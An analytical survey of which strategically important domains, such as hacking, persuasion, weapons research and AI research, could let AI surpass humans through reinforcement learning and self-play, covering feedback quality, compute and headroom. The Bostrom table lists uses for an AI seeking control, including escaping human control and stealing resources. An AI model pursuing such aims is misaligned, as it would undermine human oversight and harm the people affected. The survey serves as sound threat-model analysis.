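# Which strategically important domains allow AI to learn past human level without human data

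## Learning past human level, and the domains where it would confer power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire most of their skill from data. The most widely used systems learn mostly from records of human activity, such as text, program code, images and recorded movements, which contain what people already know how to do. But a few programs have far surpassed the best people, most famously at chess and the board game Go, by practising and learning from the results. Whether AI can do the same elsewhere depends on the domain, because practice helps only where each attempt produces a result that can be scored. The answer matters most in domains that would give power to whoever excelled in them, such as hacking, weapons research or political strategy.

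### Copying people and learning from results

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, each attempt gets a numerical score called a reward for how well it went, and training strengthens the behavior that earned higher rewards.

A robot arm could learn to throw a ball into a basket by imitation or by reinforcement learning. For imitation, engineers record a person making a thousand throws, perhaps six in ten of which go in, and adjust the arm's control program until it produces the same movements from the same starting positions. For reinforcement learning, they let the arm throw, at first almost at random, while a sensor in the basket registers 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Training makes the movements that led to a 1 more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start of the throw to the reward.

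The two procedures optimise different quantities. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. Imitation in its simplest form, which roboticists call behaviour cloning, looks for the π that maximises the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation and action. Reinforcement learning looks for the π with the highest expected reward over episodes that the system itself generates. The imitation formula does not include whether the ball goes in the basket. Suppose one throw would go in nine times out of ten, but the person never made it. Imitation counts that throw as an error because it departs from the record, while reinforcement learning favours it over everything the person did, provided the arm finds it at some point.

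For this reason, the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) treats demonstrations as an upper limit on the performance of a system that only copies them. To exceed that limit, engineers need a measure of performance, which the reward provides. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a learner without such a corrective signal also copies the expert's mistakes.

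"Upper bound" is slightly too strong, because a model that copies many people can combine what different people know and cancel some of their errors where they err in different directions. But it gets no direct signal in favour of a better move that nobody in the record made. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports an imitation method that scored on average 5.33 times as much as the demonstrator across six Atari video games, though its training never used the game score. The gain still depended on added rewards for curiosity and for reaching a wide variety of states, which in such games tends to go together with surviving and scoring.

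Go provides a cleaner comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network in two ways. One copy learned to predict the moves of human experts. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. The copy trained on human moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

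Sometimes people can give a robot almost no successful demonstrations to copy. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) had operators steer robots by virtual-reality controller through three delicate tasks. The robots had to move a plate of eight round tomatoes, pass a marker between grippers and stand it upright, and pour wine into a glass. The operators succeeded in at most one of ten attempts. The researchers then had a coding agent write a filter that restrains commands likely to end in failure, and revise it after each round based on what had gone wrong. With the filter on, operators succeeded in 70 to 90% of attempts, and robots that learned from the recordings, with the same filter running, succeeded in 60 to 70%. The tasks were difficult largely because of the remote control, since people pour wine by hand every day. Still, the operators produced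 almost no successes for robots to imitate until a filter built with information about outcomes restrained their commands.

### Three meanings of "without human data"

Researchers apply this phrase to quite different arrangements, and a result for one does not automatically carry over to the others.

In the strictest sense, learning without human data means learning from no human examples at all. AlphaGo Zero qualifies, as does its successor AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess. DeepMind (2017), which built both, described its ambition as superhuman performance "with no human input". People did supply the rules of Go, which also provided the reward because they determine who has won.

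"Without human data" has a looser meaning for language models, which first learn to continue text from an enormous quantity of human writing, a stage called pretraining. It means that the gains after pretraining come from rewards rather than demonstrations. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes how the developers gave a pretrained model no worked solutions and rewarded it by fixed rules, which checked whether the final answer was correct, the code ran properly, and the output had the required format. The model began to check its own work and switch approach midway, though nobody had demonstrated this during the reward stage.

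R1-Zero still depended heavily on human writing. That writing contains many examples of people checking their calculations, and a model that produced random characters would almost never reach a correct answer, so the rewards would have had almost nothing to reinforce. R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full DeepSeek-R1 the developers alternated training on rewards with training on examples, including a set of about 800,000 drawn from the model's own best answers and other material.

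In its weakest sense, "without human data" means only that nobody writes out the solutions or grades each answer by hand. People still supply the questions and build the verifier, a program that automatically decides whether an answer is right. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits its gains to "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources", and not to large-scale human annotation. Where no reliable signal was available, DeepSeek's researchers used human annotation and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

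Most present systems fit one of the two looser descriptions, and many fit both. R1-Zero began with human text and was then trained on problems with checks that people had devised. The Go result therefore proves less about such systems than people sometimes think. It shows that demonstrations are unnecessary when the rules define success, but not what happens in a domain where nobody can write down what success is. Starting from human text need not limit how capable a system becomes. The text supplies a first set of attempts, and if the reward measures the result itself, later attempts can surpass the human ones.

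### Silver and Sutton's argument for experience

The best-known case for moving from imitation to practice is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton devised several of the field's basic algorithms. They argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that experience, meaning data a system generates by interacting with its environment, must take over. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, summarises their history of AI through landmark systems: AlphaGo for the era of simulation, the language model GPT-3 for the era of human data, and the mathematics program AlphaProof for the start of the era of experience in 2024.

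Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have used up most of the data sources good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will. Existing records also don't contain new theorems and technologies, because these lie outside what people understand. Synthetic data generated by a fixed procedure would not help for long, in their view, because an improving system soon outgrows it. Data from experience gets better as the system improves. For example, a stronger player gets into harder positions and so produces more instructive games.

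Silver and Sutton see human judgement as a second ceiling. Developers often train language models on the opinions of raters who compare answers before anyone has acted on them. Raters cannot reward a good idea that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. People can still provide these, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tastes, but an expert's mark for the recipe would not count. A user might ask to get fitter, and the system would then build its reward from heart rate, sleep and step counts, adjusting the mix when the user is dissatisfied.

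Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The point about content is the stronger of the two, though a good imitator might reach some discoveries by combining things already on record. The point about supply is empirical, and the essay gives no figures for it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, consider the shortage less serious. They list it among several possible obstacles and think that self-generated interaction data may overcome it "relatively smoothly". They also list recent mathematical results by AI, including a single batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer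 can check. AI therefore now produces theorems that were in nobody's data. However, mathematics has unusually dependable checks, so one would expect Silver and Sutton to be right there first.

It is much less clear that the rest of the world will supply rewards of similar quality. Silver and Sutton think it has plenty, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels. But they concede that earlier reinforcement learning never got from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones, and that real-world experience takes time. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight, and they describe this delay as a possible "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

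Physicists made this point at a panel reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025). Kyle Cranmer expected the method to work well where many experiments can be run quickly and almost for free, as in Go, whereas experiments on physical systems take time and money. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gave the example of steering the proton beams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a learner's mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that the approach belongs in areas where mistakes are small and a system can learn from them to avoid big ones. This restriction rules out learning by direct trial in some of the domains that matter most for power.

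Both men now have a commercial interest in the thesis. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is committed to reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, practice in simulators will not be enough on its own.

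### The domains that confer power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* gives the purpose of each. Each superpower resembles a familiar kind of human work.

| Cognitive superpower | Use to an AI seeking control | Nearest human work |
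|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | AI research |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals, overcoming opposition | Military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering what people do, escaping human control | Persuasion |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control | Computer security |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Science and engineering |
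| Economic productivity | Money | Most paid work, from programming to driving |

On this approach, a domain is strategically important if skill in it contributes to at least one of the six. Mathematics is not on the list but qualifies indirectly, through cryptography, engineering and the design of learning algorithms.

Bostrom credits an AI with a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so outdoing the best human hacker is not enough for the hacking superpower. An AI could also meet this standard through speed or collective size rather than superior skill. Barak and Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that Bostrom counts both as forms of superintelligence. A million copies of a competent programmer, working around the clock, might achieve more than a few brilliant ones.

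The six also affect one another. An AI that was strong at AI research might use that skill to acquire social skills it lacked, and if that works, intelligence amplification is the most consequential of the six. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that much more intelligence brings correspondingly more power, a premise behind the whole list. He argues that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without bringing such a gain in power, and that a superintelligence might stand to people as an elephant stands to a mouse.

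If Davis is wrong, the power AI would confer depends heavily on how many of the six it can learn from feedback. An AI that surpassed everyone else in all of them could probably prevail against united opposition, and so could a small group that controlled it. Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to lie in short-term work that someone can grade. If practice takes AI past people only in such work, its human opponents would remain competitive in strategy and could use similar AI tools for the rest.

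## What feedback must be like for a machine to learn from it

The scores that reinforcement learning depends on differ greatly in how quickly they arrive, how much they cost and how reliable they are. A program can determine the winner of a finished game of Go instantly, but finding out whether a new diet lengthens people's lives takes decades.

### Wei's five properties

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many answers take far less work to check than to find. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both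 solvable and easy to check.

Wei breaks "verifiable" down into five properties. The sudoku, the diet and the hexagons below are Wei's own examples.

| Property | What it requires | A task that has it | A task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Solving a sudoku | Writing a funeral speech |
| Fast checking | A check takes seconds | Writing a short program that comes with tests | Designing a healthy diet |
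| Scalable checking | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Writing formal proofs, which any number of computers can check | Tuning the Large Hadron Collider, since there is only one |
| Low noise | The check follows the quality of the solution closely | A competition problem with an answer key | Choosing a sales pitch on the evidence of one call |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon | Guessing a password |

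The speed and scale of feedback matter because a neural network learns through a very large number of small adjustments. A thousand computers that each check one answer per second check 86 million in a day, while a five-year diet trial gives its first result after five years.

The password shows why the last property belongs on the list. Everyone agrees which password is right, and a computer can test guesses quickly, in parallel and without error. But if the password is thirty random letters, practice is useless, because a guess with 29 correct letters scores the same as a guess with none. If each guess instead returned the number of correct letters, a guesser could fix them one at a time in at most 26 × 30 = 780 tries. So verifier's law fails if "easy to check" means only that a quick and accurate check exists. *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, a post on the blog Educating Silicon,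 similarly points out that when a program rejects a proof or code, the rejection contains no hint about what to change.

Wei replies that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives a continuous score, so a model that solves 43 of 100 problems ranks above one that solves 41. But this score doesn't measure how close a failed proof came to being correct. Averaging helps only a learner that already succeeds some of the time.

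Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. Nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties, and Wei remarks that a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore supports half of the law, that AI tends to master what people can check, but it includes too few hard-to-check tasks to show how much worse AI does on them.

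### Expensive, delayed, noisy or missing

People often call a task "hard to verify" without saying why. Each check may take a lot of resources, the result may come late, luck may distort it, or people may not agree on what a good result would be. A solution to one of these problems may not help with another.

Expense is the easiest problem to deal with, because developers can pay. They can also do much of the work in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests lets people check code without reading through it. Pareto, a company that sells training tasks to AI developers, reports that one expert may spend 30 to 40 hours building a single task and its checker. But a finished checker can score any number of attempts for little more than the price of electricity, whereas every laboratory experiment uses up materials and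 machine time.

More money does little to shorten delays in feedback. A developer can test a thousand diets at once and still wait years for the first result. The developer can learn sooner by measuring something that changes earlier, such as cholesterol after two months instead of heart attacks after twenty years. Such a measurement is a proxy, a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Once a system optimises the proxy, it may stop tracking that outcome, for instance if a diet lowers cholesterol but damages the kidneys. A simulator, a program that stands in for part of the world, can also shorten the wait if somebody understands that part well enough to write one or has enough data to train one.

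Repetition reduces the effect of noise. If one sales pitch succeeds in 10% of calls and another in 20%, then after about 100 calls with each, the gap will be about twice the typical chance variation, which is enough to tell them apart with fair confidence. If the success rates are 10% and 11%, the same confidence takes about 7,500 calls with each. A call centre could make that many calls in days, but a country cannot fight enough wars to compare two strategies this way. Repetition also removes only random error. If the people who grade answers consistently prefer a confident tone, collecting more grades will not remove that bias.

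When people disagree about what is good, more data will not resolve the disagreement. Somebody has to choose a standard, perhaps by writing down criteria, taking a vote or letting each user decide. The system can then become very good by that standard, but people who reject the standard will not value the improvement. Educating Silicon suggests using a language model to judge essays, because recognising a good book is much easier than writing one. According to the post, this would probably work for a while, but the model's judgements would then drift away from human ones. A model judge makes essays easier to grade, but people will still disagree about which ones are good.

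Educating Silicon compares domains by the speed and cost of their feedback. Games, mathematics and programming provide the fastest and cheapest feedback. Among sources that involve people, the best are records of online behaviour, such as clicks and purchases, which companies like Google and Meta have optimised against for years. In the physical world, data costs more and results take longer. A new test, sensor or simulator can change a domain's position.

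### The effective horizon length

Delayed feedback also increases the computation needed for learning. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) estimates the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the estimate depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length. Epoch AI, a research group, defines this as the amount of data it takes to determine whether a small change to the system has improved or worsened its performance.

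When a developer slightly alters a chatbot, a few words of output may be enough to show whether the change helped it write grammatical English, but it may take several years of accounts to show whether the change helped it run a company profitably.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. For a system that answers customer-service calls, Cotra's best guess is a horizon substantially shorter than a call, which lasts a few minutes, though it might be as long as the call. Much of the skill lies in producing sensible English, where a mistake shows almost at once, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Cotra also considers the possibility that a transformative AI needs some abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and for these the horizon could be years long too.

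Cotra's formula for the computation is:

training compute = F · H · K · P^α

- F is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For reading, CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, puts this at three or four words.
- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
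- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. Cotra bases them on theory and on experiments with existing networks.

The model needs K · P^α horizons' worth of experience. Multiplying this by H gives the number of subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the number of operations.

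Cotra's central value for F is about 10^16. If K · P^α is 10^15, a round number at the low end of the estimates, a horizon of one subjective second requires 10^16 × 1 × 10^15 = 10^31 operations. The computation is proportional to H if the other values stay the same, so a horizon of one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, requires about 3 × 10^38 operations.

Cotra's median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on the horizon. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called H the biggest source of uncertainty for models of this kind. Some parts of the forecast have held up better than others. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Faster growth means that training at a given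 horizon becomes feasible sooner, but a task with a long horizon would still take more compute than a similar one with a short horizon.

For domains outside the computer, the formula if anything underestimates the difficulty, because it counts the model's operations but leaves out the time and cost of whatever the model is practising on. Cotra notes that training with a long horizon would take far too long at human speed, which is a handful of steps per second, and expects that the model would have to run thousands per second. A simulated company can run that fast, but patients, voters and steel bridges can't, so long-horizon training in the real world would be slow however many chips the developer owns.

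### How many bits an episode delivers

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two ways of training by how much information they provide, measured in bits. A bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

An event with probability p carries −log2 p bits of information when it happens, so rare events are more informative. Suppose a model has probability p of succeeding at a task, and the reward shows only whether it succeeded. A success then provides −log2 p bits and a failure −log2(1−p) bits. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average information per episode:

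H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

H here stands for entropy, not Cotra's horizon. The average information per attempt peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. It falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 bits at 1%. At a 1% success rate, a success provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides almost no information because it was expected.

Pretraining on human text gives much richer feedback. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) and is then given the correct one. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, the correct token provides at most about 16 bits. A model that already knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn, and one trained on a lot of text can often predict the next token, so Ord assumes about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, Ord estimates that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters,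 which can store about 30 trillion bits, and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

According to Educating Silicon, a Go player chooses from about 250 options some 200 times a game. The result of a game between equal players provides 1 bit of information, or 0.005 bits per move. Copying an expert's game could provide up to log2 250 ≈ 8 bits per move, or 1,600 per game, though less once the learner could predict many of the moves. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, overtook the network that copied experts. Each game took few resources, so it could play an enormous number of them. It also always had an opponent of its own strength, which, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out, keeps the success rate near the 50% at which the result is most informative.

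A model might write a million tokens on a software task before a checker passes or fails the result. Ord considers this a reasonable guess for tasks that OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, completed about half the time and that took people about an hour and a half. Even at the ideal success rate, the reward provides one millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, provides three million times as much. Since each token takes a similar amount of computation to produce and learn from, the gap per unit of computation is also in the millions.

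A project that lasts a month and ends in success or failure gives the learner at most one bit of information per month. Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who calls this "a slow way to make progress". Running a thousand such projects in parallel would yield up to a thousand bits, about what pretraining gets from 330 tokens, or half a page of text, but the learner could still use the results to change its approach only twelve times a year. A fast AI might do a person's month of work in a day, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow or customers to respond.

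Ord gives several reasons why reinforcement learning works better than one would expect from these numbers. The numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use to anyone. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can work with so little information because it teaches narrow skills in depth.

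A developer can also get more than one bit from an episode, most simply by giving partial credit. Ord notes that a reward given as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few. Another way is to score the steps as well as the result, so that a wrong answer still earns credit for a good start. Patel cites the DeepSeek-R1 paper on how hard it has been to find step scores that work well for language models. Educating Silicon first called step scores a key technique for making mathematics and code learnable, but corrected this a few weeks later because DeepSeek had shown that rewarding results was enough.

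AlphaGo Zero got its extra signal from search. At each position it looked ahead through possible continuations, and training pushed the network towards the moves that came out best, so the network could learn from every move as well as from the final result. This signal followed entirely from the rules of Go and the network's own judgements, but working it out took computation, which training saved the network from having to repeat. Educating Silicon describes search against a checker as trading "compute for information". A learner can make this trade only if it can work out the consequences of a move without making it, which is possible in Go but not, in any comparable way, for someone planning a coup.

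The success rate may matter as much as the length of the episode. Patel compares the two kinds of training for a learner that guesses at random among 100,000 words. Being shown the correct word provides 16.6 bits of information, while guessing a word and being told whether it is right provides about 0.0002 bits on average. Low success rates also make training erratic. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the developer runs 64 attempts per problem, 94% of problems will produce no successes to reinforce.

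This is why practice works best on tasks that a model can already sometimes do. Pretraining gets the model to that point, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and developers then choose problems of suitable difficulty. Pareto reports that AI companies often ask for tasks that a model completes in one to seven out of ten tries, which means each attempt provides about 0.5 to 1 bit of information. In one of its data science projects, about 70% of the tasks needed adjusting to fit the range the companies wanted. To train a model beyond what people can do, developers need a supply of ever harder problems, each just within the model's reach. Self-play produces these automatically, but in most other domains somebody has to write them.

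People seem to learn much more from an experience than its final result. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur whose company has failed. By Ord's measure, a pass-or-fail result like this provides at most one bit of information, but she has also learned a great deal about customers, employees and investors. An AI could similarly get far more than one bit from a month of work if it learned to predict what happens during the work as well as how it ends.

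### Room above the best humans

Even perfect feedback cannot take a system past human level if people already perform as well as possible. A domain's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons it might be small. A task may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well.

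Long-range weather forecasting shows that plentiful feedback doesn't guarantee much room for improvement. Forecasters all over the world find out every day whether they were right, but the weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. After about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, simulations do worse than the historical average for the place. Better instruments add little. If errors grew tenfold every three days, for example, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only nine days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable too, which would limit how precisely a superintelligence could manipulate people.

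Arvind Narayanan's talk slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the April 2025 essay of the same name that he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, describe three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess the limit is computational, so a machine that calculates more will play better. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. In medical research the necessary knowledge does not exist yet, and more thinking cannot replace the missing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most tasks are not like chess.

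For some tasks, the essay attributes the limit to "irreducible error", meaning error that remains because the events themselves are partly random. Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance is already close to this limit in many areas, and they make two predictions:

- AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They have in mind particularly teams of humans, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
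- AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans, on the same terms, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Both predictions leave some room for argument, since neither quantifies "meaningfully". An AI that beat the average person, or a lone expert without tools, would not refute the forecasting prediction. The persuasion prediction covers only what people do against their own interest, so an AI could be far better than any human at changing opinions, or at selling people things they are glad to have, without contradicting it.

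The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Human forecasting has improved. Political scientist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than the previous best, and the forecasting site Metaculus later developed better ways of combining many people's predictions. The AI Futures Project argues that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have placed it at the level of professional pundits. This is a good argument against assuming that today's best forecasters are the best possible, but it does not show how much room for improvement is left. The group also concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, closer to its limit than, say, energy generation.

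In medical research and other fields where lack of knowledge limits progress, the two sides disagree about feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that new scientific and social knowledge will require experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will not let AI developers expand these experiments quickly. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a future AI might need far less experience than present systems. If so, slow feedback would delay AI less than the number of experiments needed today suggests.

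Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers how much forecasting could still improve. The argument that there is little room rests on a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues. The post objects that sports leagues try to keep their games unpredictable, for instance by capping salaries, but nobody designs geopolitics to be unpredictable.

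The post then uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. It makes three rough guesses at the highest score AI could reach. If the best AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on the simple models, it would score 56. If it improved on them by as much as the best team improved on earlier top forecasters, it would score 65. An analogy with chess, where programs can now give top players a handicap of more than two pawns, leads to 85. The post notes that AI helped calculate some of the figures on the scale. Scores of 56, 65 and 85 correspond to average forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62% for an event that will happen and that a prediction market puts at 50%.

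The value of gains of this size depends on how often someone can use them. A casino makes money from an advantage of a few percent because it takes the same bet thousands of times a night. A government with slightly better forecasts than its rivals would benefit most in decisions it makes constantly, such as where to send patrols or which shipments to inspect. It could rely on them much less in a decision it makes only once, such as whether to start a war.

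## Games: learning by playing against oneself

The programs that surpassed people at Go and chess without human examples learned through self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. The method has since worked in poker and board wargames. Game theory explains why it is dependable with two opposed players and much less so with several.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both learned by repeating four steps.

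1. A neural network takes in the position and returns a probability p for each possible move and a number v, its estimate of the final result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win.
2. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search tries out continuations, 1,600 of them in AlphaGo Zero. It prefers moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. At each new position it reaches, the network estimates the result, and the search adds this estimate to the running averages of the moves that led there. Good moves attract more and more visits, and the share of visits that each move ends up with becomes a new probability, π.
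3. The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. For the positions that came up, training shifts p towards π and v towards z. The next games start from the improved network.

Training minimises this quantity, summed over positions:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second, summed over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large.

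Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a knight and 5% to a quiet rook move. The search finds that the capture loses the queen three moves later, and it ends with 10% of its visits on the capture and 70% on the rook move. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these percentages. In similar positions, the network will then suggest the rook move immediately, so the search can look further ahead.

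The self-play loop needs no human teacher because the network plays better with search than without it, so it can always learn from the moves that search finds. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's finished network scored 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had trained for several months. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later played new variants more often than the known ones. After 40 days of training, a larger network beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

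Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. Training used a lot of hardware, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games in parallel. The table gives the final results, with AlphaZero's training times from Packt Hub and its match results from Scientific American.

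| Program | Game | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91% of games |
| AlphaZero | Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

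The same method worked across games, but skill learned in one game did not transfer to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### Why games suit self-play

Educating Silicon lists the conditions that made Go and chess so favourable for self-play. The most important is a perfect simulator. The rules fully define Go, so a program that applies them reproduces the game exactly, and what works in training also works in a real match.

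The simulator also takes little compute to run. For Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each turn lasts half a second, researchers wrote a simulator that can run 42.8 million turns per second on a single graphics chip. Playing that many turns at human pace would take about eight months.

The rules also decide who has won, and the opponent is always about as good as the learner. Educating Silicon adds that games of Go and chess are fairly short, that players have at most a few hundred options per move, and that developers know how to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Later programs have succeeded at longer games and at games with more options. Cycling is a more basic problem, and is easiest to see in a much simpler game.

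### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Zero-sum means that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Let x and y be the two players' strategies, which may involve choosing at random, and let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings. The theorem states that

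max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V

The first player has a strategy that wins at least V on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has one that loses at most V on average whatever the first player does. Together, these strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by switching. If the game treats both players alike, or if they take turns going first, V is zero and nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average.

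In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock then earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These averages add up to zero, so a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy.

This is why a program can learn such a game without human data. An equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent, so the program does not need to know how people play. But the strategy is not guaranteed to win. Against someone who always plays rock, an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors only breaks even on average, while a player who had studied that opponent would win every round. This limitation matters little in Go or poker, because even the best human players make mistakes that lose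 to sound play.

The theorem does not guarantee that self-play will find the equilibrium. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock, and each new version learns whatever beats the previous one. The second version plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. A developer who checked only whether each version beat its predecessor would see steady progress, even though the fourth version is no better than the first.

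One fix is to train each version against the whole record of earlier play instead of only the latest version. New versions still switch between rock, paper and scissors, but each move's share of the record approaches a third. Another fix is to change the strategy in small steps and pull it slightly towards random play, so that it converges on the equal mix instead of circling it.

AlphaGo Zero's training showed no such oscillation. Go players see the whole board, so unlike players of games with hidden information, they never need to randomise their moves to keep an opponent guessing.

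### Poker, Stratego and hidden information

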